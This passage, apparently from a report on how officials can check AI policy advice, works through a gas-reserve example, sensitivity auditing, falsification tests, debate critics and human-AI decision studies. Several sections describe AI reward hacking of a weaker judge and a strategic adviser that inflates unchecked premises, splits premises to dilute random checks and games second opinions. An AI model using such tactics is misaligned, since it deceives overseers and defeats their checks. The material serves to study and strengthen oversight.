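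The deeper error was in the equations. In the main model of the early 1990s, water entered the cracks in the rock only once the pores were almost full. Measurements showed that the pores were not full, which by this theory meant that very little water was flowing. The measurements therefore supported the low range only if the theory was right. As evidence of higher flows accumulated, scientists realised that the pores could not carry so much water and that it had to be running down the cracks. Flint, Flint and colleagues write in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain* that a simple description from 1983 had already assumed 6 millimetres a year flowing largely through cracks. They think it was perhaps closer to the view of 2000 than any model in between.

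Trying other values for the flow in the same equations could not have shown that the equations were wrong. In 1991 the project took the better approach of also running a second model, in which water flowed mainly through cracks.

### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, a checklist for models that influence policy. It covers the numbers in a model, but also who built it, what they left out and whether it answers the right question. The table lists the seven rules as worded in *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), each with a question an official could ask about the gas reserve.

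| Rule | Question for the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Is the model bigger than the decision requires? |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | What did the AI treat as irrelevant? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did the AI narrow its ranges to get a clear answer? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Which premise would an opponent attack first? |
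| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider run the calculation with other numbers? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Who would lose from the decision, and does the model count their loss? |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did the analysis change all the inputs together? |

The rules on size and transparency are especially useful with an AI, because it can easily produce a huge model. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* argues that even experts cannot understand a model with 286 interacting parts, and recommends simple models for policy. A missing term is much easier to notice in a small model, so an official could ask the AI for the smallest one that leads to the same recommendation, in a spreadsheet that others can change.

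The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the link between them was causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, on top of about 110. Researchers later audited the calculation, found 35 assumptions in it, and ranked them at a workshop that included the institute's own experts. The most important was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, since studies had found only an association. If that assumption is false, the number of extra cases is zero whatever the other inputs are. The participants also found that the most doubtful assumptions were in figures the institute had taken from other fields, rather than in its own calculation. An AI that copies a number from a published study can import assumptions in the same way.

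The European Commission recommends sensitivity auditing and has taught it to staff, but its proponents support it with cases like this one and do not compare decisions made with and without an audit. In another of their cases, about the cost of nuclear accidents, stakeholders largely rejected the model after seeing its assumptions, but that does not show whether the eventual policy was better. Issues in Science and Technology warns that opponents of a regulation can use audits to obstruct it. Auditors also make mistakes. Saltelli and colleagues admit that an audit can address the wrong problem, and a comparison with the rainfall would have shown what was wrong with their own figure for Yucca Mountain.

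### Tests that only a wrong model can fail

When the input data change, some wrong models' results change in ways that no correct model's results could. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, used this to test optimisation models that language models had written from a description in words. An optimisation model is used to find the best plan within set limits, such as the cheapest way to store a given amount of gas. Raising an upper limit can never make the best plan worse, because every plan that was possible before is still possible.

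Suppose a country must store at least 100 units of gas. Site A costs 2 million euros a unit and can hold at most 60 units. Site B costs 5 million a unit and has plenty of room. The cheapest plan puts 60 units in A and 40 in B, which costs 60 × 2 + 40 × 5 = 320 million. Now suppose the AI wrote "at least 60" for site A instead of "at most 60". Its model puts all 100 units in A and reports a cost of 200 million. A checker who does not know the right answer can still change the capacity of A and watch the cost:

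| Capacity of site A | Cost in a correct model | Cost in the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 320 million euros | 200 million euros |
| 80 units | 260 million | 200 million |
| 120 units | 200 million | 240 million |

At 120 units, the faulty model requires buying 20 units that nobody needs, so extra capacity makes the plan more expensive, which proves the model is wrong. Testing only 80 units would not have revealed the error. Another test is to set the country's gas demand to zero, which should reduce the cost to zero. The faulty model's plan would still include 60 units in A, at a cost of 120 million.

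Li and Hai built a set of such tests. For instance, raising an option's cost far enough must give the same result as removing the option, and swapping all the figures of two interchangeable options must leave the result unchanged. They proved that a correct model passes every test if the checker knows what each number stands for, such as a cost or a limit.

They tried the tests on 326 correct models from NL4OPT, a public collection of word problems, and on 6,947 copies with one error each. The tests raised no false alarms on the correct models. An earlier method, which changes a limit drastically and reports an error if the result barely moves, wrongly flagged 54.9 per cent of them. It does so because a limit with room to spare has little effect on the result even in a correct model.

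The new tests caught 56.1 per cent of the errors in five core categories. For that result, they used the correct model's structure to decide which tests applied. An official checking an AI's model would not have this, and without it the detection rate across all the errors fell from 44.5 to 29.2 per cent. The rates varied greatly by type of error:

| Error | Caught with the correct structure | Caught without it |
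|---|---|---|
| Looks for the highest cost instead of the lowest, or similar | 100% | 100% |
| "At most" instead of "at least", or the reverse | 73% | 50% |
| A cost or benefit missing from the total | 44% | 20% |
| A limit missing | 43% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 39% | 39% |
| The whole total doubled | 0% | 0% |
| An unnecessary limit added | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for the last two errors follow from proofs. Doubling the whole total does not change which plan is best. The tests cannot detect an unnecessary limit if it has no effect at any value the checker tries, though it might matter at others. Li and Hai also proved that if one number is wrong by a constant factor, a checker without the correct structure cannot find the error by changing numbers one at a time, because the result still moves in the right direction. For example, if the AI made L ten times too large, the gas formula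 would still give a higher benefit when p rises and a lower one when C rises. Only a swap between interchangeable options can expose this kind of mistake.

These tests can't detect a missing limit without the correct structure, because the model contains no value for that limit that they could change. The software rejects models that leave out a number on its list of quantities from the description, but this check would also miss private storage if the description never mentioned it.

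The promise of no false alarms also depends on that list. In a more realistic trial, language models listed the quantities and their roles and then wrote the optimisation models. The tests flagged 155 (27.6 per cent) of the 562 optimisation models that had given the correct answer to NL4OPT problems. The researchers examined the 155 and found that about 23 per cent had real faults despite the correct answer. The rest were false alarms caused by mistakes in the list, such as describing a cost per unit as a requirement.

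Asking another language model to review the work catches more errors but also flags more correct models as faulty. On a sample of 132 faulty and 60 correct models, the tests caught 48 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-flash, voting over five attempts, caught 93 per cent but wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the correct models. Many of these false alarms were objections to models that allowed fractions instead of requiring whole numbers. It makes sense to run the tests first, since their findings come with proof, and treat the reviewer's objections as leads to check.

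### Cross-checks for the gas reserve

Someone other than the AI that gave the advice should set the ranges, without relying on the AI's model. An engineer who estimates r with the AI's simulation of the pipes may repeat its mistake, much as the theory of water in pores made low flows at Yucca Mountain seem plausible. It is better to give the engineer the definition of r but not the AI's figure, and to ask what could make r unusually low.

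A second model can reveal errors in the first if a human analyst or a different AI builds it independently, starting from the question and the data without seeing the first model. Running the same AI again is a weak substitute. When Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older AI, write eight versions of a model for each NL4OPT problem, the majority answer was correct 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 35.1 per cent for a single version. For about half the problems, none of the eight was correct.

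The two models will often give different results, and adjusting one to match the other does not show which is right. After problems with quality records, the Yucca Mountain project replaced its model of how much rain enters the ground. The new model generally gave higher figures, and the project adjusted them statistically to bring them closer to the old ones. Tyler reports that the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal watchdog, found that this adjustment did not "have a strong technical basis". The new model was not clearly better than the old one, however, because it left out important measurements from the site.

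In the gas reserve example, a second analyst who remembers private storage would get −0.12 billion euros, while the AI got +0.6 billion. Averaging the two gives +0.24 billion, and the government would build the reserve by mistake. If the analysts instead compare their calculations line by line, they will find that the whole difference of 0.72 billion comes from one term.

Extreme cases with obvious answers can also expose a missing term, provided that officials describe the cases in words before looking at the formula. If there is no chance of a cut, or if the reserve cannot deliver any gas, the reserve wastes its full cost, and the formula correctly gives −1.2 billion euros. If companies already store enough gas to get through any cut, the reserve would also waste 1.2 billion, but the formula still gives +0.6 billion because it has no term for private storage.

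Somebody has to think of that case, and a factory manager is more likely to than an official who has only read the AI's report. Once s is in the formula, its threshold is one third, and the government can ask companies how much gas they hold and work out whether it would prevent more than a third of the loss.

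## Can an adviser steer the check away from a false premise?

An AI might leave out private gas storage by mistake, or because the reserve looks better without it. Rewarding a model for persuading its assessor can be enough to cause the second kind of omission, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted.

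Suppose an adviser wants the government to build the reserve and knows that officials will check whichever premise has the highest calculated value. The true chance of a cut is 10 per cent, but the adviser puts it at 30 per cent, give or take 5. It estimates the loss correctly at 10 billion euros but gives a range of 5 to 15 billion. Building looks right at every chance between 25 and 35 per cent, so the calculated value of checking the chance is zero. A loss of 5 billion would reverse the advice, so officials ask economists to study the loss. The economists confirm the estimate of 10 billion, and nobody checks the false estimate of the chance.

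The AI can also hide a false estimate by splitting it into several factors. Its 60 per cent for the share of the loss prevented could be the product of three figures of about 84 per cent each: the share of the gas that the tanks can release in time, the share of that gas that the pipes can carry, and the share that factories can use. If all three are really 73 per cent, the reserve prevents only 39 per cent of the loss and the government should not build it. But an official who corrects just one of them gets 52 per cent, which is above the threshold of 40 per cent, and concludes that the recommendation does not depend on that premise.

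How the AI frames the options has a larger effect, because no check of the report's numbers will reveal an option it left out, such as the contract with a second supplier.

An AI's stated uncertainty can affect whether the user pays to verify its advice. For this reason, Doula and colleagues treat it as a strategic signal in work described in *The Confidence Game* (2026). In their pilot study with 180 participants, feedback on each item and a scoring rule for the user roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations.

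### The best rule when you can check one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how a listener should deal with a speaker who wants a request accepted whatever the facts are, such as a consultant who wants a project to go ahead. In their main model, the speaker knows two facts and the listener can check one of them. The listener commits in advance to a rule for which fact to check after each possible message and when to accept. The speaker then says whatever gives the best chance of acceptance. The best rule minimizes the probability of either accepting a bad request or rejecting a good one.

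In the earlier version of the gas reserve example with two uncertain estimates, the government should build the reserve unless the chance of a cut, p, is only 0.1 or the share of the loss prevented, r, is only 0.2. The AI knows both numbers and always claims that both are high enough. Officials have time to check only one.

| The facts | Probability | Always check p | Always check r | Toss a coin |
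|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high enough | 60% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Only p too low | 20% | Correct | Mistake | Mistake half the time |
| Only r too low | 15% | Mistake | Correct | Mistake half the time |
| Both too low | 5% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Chance of a mistake** | | **15%** | **20%** | **17.5%** |

No rule can bring the chance of a mistake below 15 per cent. Suppose both numbers are high enough and the AI says so. If officials check p and then build, an AI whose r is too low can make the same claim and pass the same check. If they check r and then build, an AI whose p is too low can do the same. If they refuse to build, they reject a good project. So the probabilities of a mistake in the first three rows of the table always add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle because the three cases form an L in a grid of the possible facts.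 The officials can only choose which of these rows the mistake falls in, and the least likely row is the one where only r is too low.

The same method works when some mistakes cost more than others. The government's expected loss from the remaining mistakes is 70 million euros if it checks p and 100 million if it checks r, so p is again the better premise to check.

In this case the officials gain nothing by listening to the AI, but in other cases they do. Suppose each of two facts has a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and a request is good if the two scores total at least 100. An official who ignores the AI can do no better than check one score and accept the request if that score is at least 50, which leads to a mistake 25 per cent of the time. If the official instead lets the AI choose which score to show, and requires it to be at least 67, mistakes fall to about 17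 per cent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. An official can therefore let the AI choose the evidence, but should then set a higher standard for it.

Choosing which fact to check at random can also reduce mistakes. Suppose there are three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the request is good if at least two are true. The listener asks the speaker to name two true facts and checks one of them at random. A speaker with only one true fact has to name a false one as well, and the listener catches it half the time. This rule leads to the wrong decision in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the best rule without randomness.

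The model assumes that checks are never wrong and that the speaker knows all the facts, whereas an AI may not know which of its estimates is false. The model also takes the facts as given, so in the table it does no harm for the AI to know that officials always check p. But an AI that writes the whole report can choose which estimate to inflate. If it knows that officials will check p, it can report p honestly and inflate r without ever being caught. If officials instead wait until the report is final and toss a coin to choose which estimate to check, they catch the inflated one half the time, whichever it is.

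### Building up evidence from small checks

Officials who can make several checks need to know how many are enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc address this in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, with a protocol for a person who could not have produced the model's argument but can check parts of it. The claim and the records behind it stay fixed during the review. The person gives the claim an evidence score of 1 and then repeats these steps:

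1. Choose a part of the claim to check and ask the model for the details.
2. Compare the details with the records.
3. Reject the claim if the check fails. If it passes, divide the score by 1 − c × (1 − q).
4. Accept the claim once the score reaches 1 ÷ δ, and reject it if time runs out first.

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

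For a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance, the score must reach 20 before the person accepts the claim. The score starts at 1. If the claim is false, each check might fail and reduce the score to zero, and the increase after a pass is at most enough to offset that risk, so the score does not grow on average. It therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however the model answers, so the limit does not require the model to be honest. The person does need adequate answers from the model to accept a true claim.

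The protocol can be slow. Suppose the advice about the reserve depends on four premises, and officials draw one at random each time and get 95 per cent of checks right. If one premise is false, q is 0.75, so they need 12 passed checks to meet the 5 per cent limit, and good advice may pass all 12 only 54 per cent of the time. Checking each premise once avoids repeats, so it meets the same limit with four checks, and good advice passes at least 81 per cent of the time. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the protocol needs 332 passed checks.

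Checking works better when each small check tests the whole claim. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In one example, five such checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3 per cent. For a person who redoes the whole multiplication, the limit is 6.2 per cent, because that task is more error-prone. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the human error rates behind these figures. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet the 5 per cent limit.

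A model can also undermine the human side of the protocol by presenting accurate answers in a way that makes the person more likely to misread them. The value of c therefore has to hold for the most confusing answer the model could give, and an average error rate from ordinary reviews would be too optimistic. Officials can make this harder by requiring answers in a fixed format, such as the figure, the source and the page.

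The guarantee covers only claims that are either true or false, such as "every figure in this report matches its source", and not claims such as "the government should build the reserve".

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations without human participants, using a second language model as the checker. Most of the runs came from *Trust but Verify* (2026). The checker challenged weak points in the argument but did not use the evidence score, so the results do not test the guarantee. The table shows how often the checker accepted the first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

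| Test | Model answering | Model checking | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 answers | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

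On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. In another simulation, Sonnet had the correct answers to the GPQA questions but was told to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of these wrong answers, or 9 per cent when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model, though that difference could be due to chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 15 per cent. This may be because honest mistakes occur mainly on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to be wrong, while Sonnet defended wrong answers to easy questions as well.

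### Targeted or random checks?

Suppose a recommendation has 20 premises. Four are load-bearing, one of those four is false, and officials can check four premises. If they choose at random, they have a 4 in 20, or 20 per cent, chance of finding the false one. If they check the four load-bearing premises, they find it for certain, but only if their list of four is right. The table shows the chance of finding it for lists of different quality:

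| Chance that the false premise is on the list | Check all 4 on the list | 3 from the list, 1 other | 2 from the list, 2 others | 4 at random from all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 68% | 46% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 13% | 20% |

Targeted checks do better if the list has more than a 20 per cent chance of containing the false premise, which even a mediocre list should have. But a list from an adviser that is hiding something could be worse than no list. Mixing the two strategies never beats the better one here, though it gives officials who don't know how good the list is some protection against a bad one. That protection is small compared with what they could lose. Moving one check off a perfect list lowers the chance of finding the false premise by 25 percentage points, while moving one off a useless list raises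 it by only 6.

The protocol of Zhang and colleagues also lets the person follow suspicions in most rounds and draw at random in the rest, but only the random draws add to the guarantee. With the 100 requirements, making one round in five random raises the number of passed checks needed from 332 to 1,663. A person with good suspicions may still find more errors this way in practice.

An AI can also weaken random checks by splitting its harmless premises into smaller ones. If one premise in the report is false and officials check four at random, raising the total from 20 to 40 in this way cuts their chance of finding the false one from 20 to 10 per cent. Officials, rather than the AI, should therefore decide what counts as one premise.

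Officials may also hope that random checks will deter an adviser from cheating. If they use three checks on the list and one on a random premise outside it, an adviser that puts a false premise outside the list has a 1 in 16 chance of being caught. It would still gain on average unless the penalty were more than 15 times what it gains from having its advice accepted. Four fully random checks would lower that threshold to four times the gain. A consultancy might lose that much in future contracts, but it is hard to say what would deter a language model in the same way.

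A better way to guard against a bad list is to test whether changing each of the other 16 premises would change the recommendation, without yet verifying them. An analyst can put a different value into the formula in minutes, while finding out whether the original value is true might take weeks. As before, the formula and the options should not come from the adviser.

### Can a rival model find the decisive flaw?

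Officials could ask people who know the gas market to draw up the list before they see the AI's own, or give the job to a rival model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested model critics on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the critic made the judge more accurate and reduced the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement.

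The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less of its own work. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts, but with a critic it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent. An official could make the same mistake by accepting the rival's objection without checking it.

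People can benefit from hearing both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose correctly rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Among those who questioned a single copy arguing for one side, it went from 51 to 49 per cent. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and 58 per cent is not far above guessing.

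A critic rewarded for winning can also mislead. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against the model that solved maths problems, it learned to write longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, and the solver's accuracy no longer declined. Officials could likewise ask a rival for one short objection, naming a premise and the evidence that would show it to be false.

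Whether the rival would pick the right premise is less certain. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that one system found more minor flaws than human reviewers but fewer critical ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI reviewers had trouble finding contradictions that a language model had planted in papers, and did even worse on real mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) warns that such tools detect some types of error much better than others, and that people could exploit the known gaps. A strategic adviser could also exploit them, by choosing a false premise of the type the rival is worst at detecting.

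A second model catches some errors that the first one misses, but many remain. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57 per cent of the errors, compared with 43 per cent for two reviews by Opus. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus.

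Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. That makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, using the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of judges. Forecasting errors can be much more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Newer models may differ more from one another, but a rival model could easily accept a wrong probability of a supply cut because it would have given a similar figure itself.

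An adviser that expects a second opinion can also adjust its advice to offset it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser that has to choose one recommendation before it knows whether the client will also consult another AI. The client weights each recommendation by how much they trust its source. Suppose officials average two estimates of the chance of a supply cut, and the adviser wants the average to be 30 per cent. If it expects the other estimate to be 10 per cent, it can give 50. Officials can defeat this by asking each model which past supply cuts its estimate is based on, and checking those.

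## Does checking key assumptions improve decisions in practice?

No published controlled trial seems to have tested whether analysts who use the key assumptions check are right more often than those who don't. The closest evidence comes from intelligence papers, experiments on a related technique, and studies of people who receive AI advice. Training gets people to check more, but there is little evidence so far that they then reach better conclusions.

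### Intelligence papers

A 2004 US law requires intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, according to the doctoral dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. In its standards for the papers that agencies publish, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also tells analysts to distinguish their assumptions from the underlying intelligence and to consider alternatives where appropriate. These standards presumably also cover papers that an AI helped to write. But an analyst can label an assumption correctly without finding out whether it is true.

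For the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts at intelligence agencies in 2014. None of the agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis, so they knew little about whether the techniques worked. The agencies did grade samples of their papers, but the graders did not specifically examine the techniques or try to score accuracy.

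The RAND researchers then read 63 papers themselves:

| Papers | Number read | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Papers that used a technique covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This is limited support for the techniques, because ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, which cover several outcomes by definition. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that were already more open. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right, and they warned that the sample was too small to draw conclusions about the agencies' work in general.

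Only one of the 63 papers was built around a key assumptions check. It listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment and, for each one, gave the evidence for and against it and the consequences if it was wrong. The RAND researchers thought this worked well for specialists but doubted that it would suit a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

They also found that a National Intelligence Council memo relied on a crucial assumption they considered open to challenge, and they thought an explicit check of it would have improved the memo. Many of the council's papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses, so readers did not learn what would follow if those assumptions were wrong.

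In the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they never used the techniques, despite the law. Analysts trained in the techniques were more likely to use them. Those who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, but to a lesser extent.

### Experiments on a related technique

Researchers have tested the key assumptions check less carefully than analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's table of evidence and explanations. The two methods differ, but both have analysts test how much their conclusion depends on a few critical items.

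Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. Most were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. Analysts in one group had half a day of training in analysis of competing hypotheses and were told to use it, while those in the other worked however they liked.

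The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Treating the 12 facts as independent, the researchers calculated a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, which made it the best answer.

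| What the analysts did | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Tested whether changed assumptions would alter their conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training greatly increased the number of analysts who tested their assumptions, but trained and untrained analysts were about equally likely to choose the correct tribe. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its results are compatible with training making analysts anywhere from roughly 25 percentage points less likely to be right to almost 30 points more likely.

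One possible reason the extra checking did not help is that analysts neglected population shares. The Acanda tribe makes up 5 per cent of the population and the Conda 30 per cent. An analyst who ignores this and uses only the 12 facts would find the two tribes about equally likely, at roughly one third each. The technique gives no guidance on population shares, and an analyst who left them out of the table could vary every entry without discovering the omission, as with the private storage missing from the gas formula.

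In a questionnaire after the task, the trained analysts were much better than the untrained ones at rating which facts were informative, but this did not lead to better answers. Their estimates for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent. They added up to an average of 177 per cent, compared with 154 per cent in the untrained group, though that difference could be due to chance.

Few of the trained analysts followed the technique exactly. They were supposed to choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, but only 5 of the 25 relied on the evidence against each tribe alone. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which is arguably more sensible. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook also changes the method, by having analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. So the experiment tests the technique as analysts apply it,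 and a stricter version might do better or worse.

Other results are more favourable. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reviewed published research and found moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues against the group's view. However, Dhami and colleagues point out that several earlier experiments on competing hypotheses had only 24 to 27 participants, and that some control-group participants already knew the technique. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) tested a method for defining analytical questions. Its findings suggest that the method helped participants notice critical information and improved their accuracy.

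None of this settles whether a key assumptions check works. Artner and colleagues proposed a suitable trial, in which one group of analysts uses a technique, a control group does not, and researchers compare their results under realistic working conditions. Researchers could run a similar trial with AI advice. They could give officials a set of reports, half of which have recommendations that depend on a false premise, ask some of the officials to do the check, and compare how often each group rejects the bad advice. The sound reports would show whether the check also makes officials reject good advice.

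### When AI advice stops people from checking

AI advice can also change how much people investigate for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who receives advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. Even though this person understands the advice perfectly and weighs it rationally, their final decision can be worse on average than without the advice.

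In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Benefit of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding. The average benefit to patients is 0.364, and the tests take effort worth 0.244 from the doctor. If an AI identifies every severe case correctly but cannot tell the other two groups apart, the doctor treats the severe cases and sends everybody else home untreated, without tests. The average benefit then falls by 17.6 per cent, to 0.10 × 3 = 0.30.

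The doctor stops testing because the advice makes further tests less valuable. Once the severe cases are gone, treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients. Even perfect tests, by finding the low-risk patients who would benefit, could gain an average of only one third of a point per remaining patient, which is not worth the effort. The doctor is better off, with 0.30 and no effort instead of 0.364 − 0.244 = 0.12 after subtracting the effort of testing. The patients are worse off because they lose the benefit of the tests, while only the doctor saves effort.

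Officials could be in the doctor's position. When an AI's report makes a decision look nearly settled, an official saves weeks of work by not checking further, but the public suffers if the decision is wrong. Stopping may still be right if the official's time is also very valuable to the public.

Chen and colleagues proved that advice cannot make decisions worse in their model when there are only two possible states, such as "the patient is ill" and "the patient is healthy". Advice can make decisions worse when there are three or more states, so the guarantee does not cover a decision about the gas reserve, which depends on several uncertain premises.

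Advice can also direct attention to the wrong place. In another example, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. Advice that makes the routine category look more likely shifts some attention to it from the important ones. This shows that the effect is possible, but the loss in this example is only about 0.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues also show that improving advice can make decisions worse at first, because it may discourage people from checking before the advice is accurate enough to replace their checks.

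These results come from a model and don't show how often real officials behave this way. To find out, Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, searches and verification as well as final decisions. A ministry could log which premises its staff check before and after it introduces an AI adviser. If the number of checks falls, it can examine whether the dropped checks used to change decisions.

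### Counting the same evidence twice

The doctor in that model uses the advice correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the common mistake of treating an AI's opinion as independent evidence when it is based on information the person already has.

Suppose an official puts the chance of a gas supply cut at 10 per cent, then reads an intelligence report that should double the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18 per cent. The reserve is worth building only if the probability is above 20 per cent, so the official should advise against it. But the AI has read the same report and also warns of a cut. If the official treats this as a separate warning of equal strength and doubles the odds again to 4:9, the probability rises to 31 per cent and the government builds the reserve by mistake.

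In the model, the harm depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. When the overlap is small, the advice helps even people who make this mistake. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a stronger one can improve them. When it is large, it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Amin and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions worsened diagnoses in some cases because the radiologists combined them poorly with their own information.

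An official can reduce the risk by asking the AI which sources its estimate relies on and crossing out those already taken into account. This may be difficult when the estimate comes from the AI's training data, since the AI may not be able to name the sources.

### Showing people what they have missed

An AI could instead point out information that people are not using. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure the value of such information from past decisions. They calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by knowing both people's decisions and a piece of information than by knowing the decisions alone. The difference is small if the information is irrelevant or if people's decisions already reflect it.

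The researchers tested the idea with 421 Americans who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses alone, then saw an AI's predictions and could revise the estimates. The study used two AIs of similar accuracy. One used four features that participants could understand, such as living area and the number of fireplaces. The other also used two features whose meaning was hidden from participants, so it could add more to what participants already knew.

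Across all types of explanation, the AI with the extra information reduced participants' average error by 6.27 percentage points, compared with 5.65 for the AI without it. An official choosing between two equally accurate advisers should therefore prefer the one that has information the ministry lacks.

The researchers also varied the explanation that came with each prediction. Some participants saw SHAP, a standard method that shows how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Others saw SHAP plus a new explanation, which highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. The table shows the results for the AI with more to add:

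| Explanation | Reduction in error, percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.50 | 5.86 to 7.14 |
| SHAP | 5.20 | 4.53 to 5.87 |
| SHAP and the new explanation | 7.11 | 6.57 to 7.65 |

The new explanation did clearly better than SHAP alone, but its small lead over no explanation could be due to chance. SHAP alone did worse than no explanation, so an official who asks an AI to explain everything may make worse use of its advice than one who sees only the conclusion.

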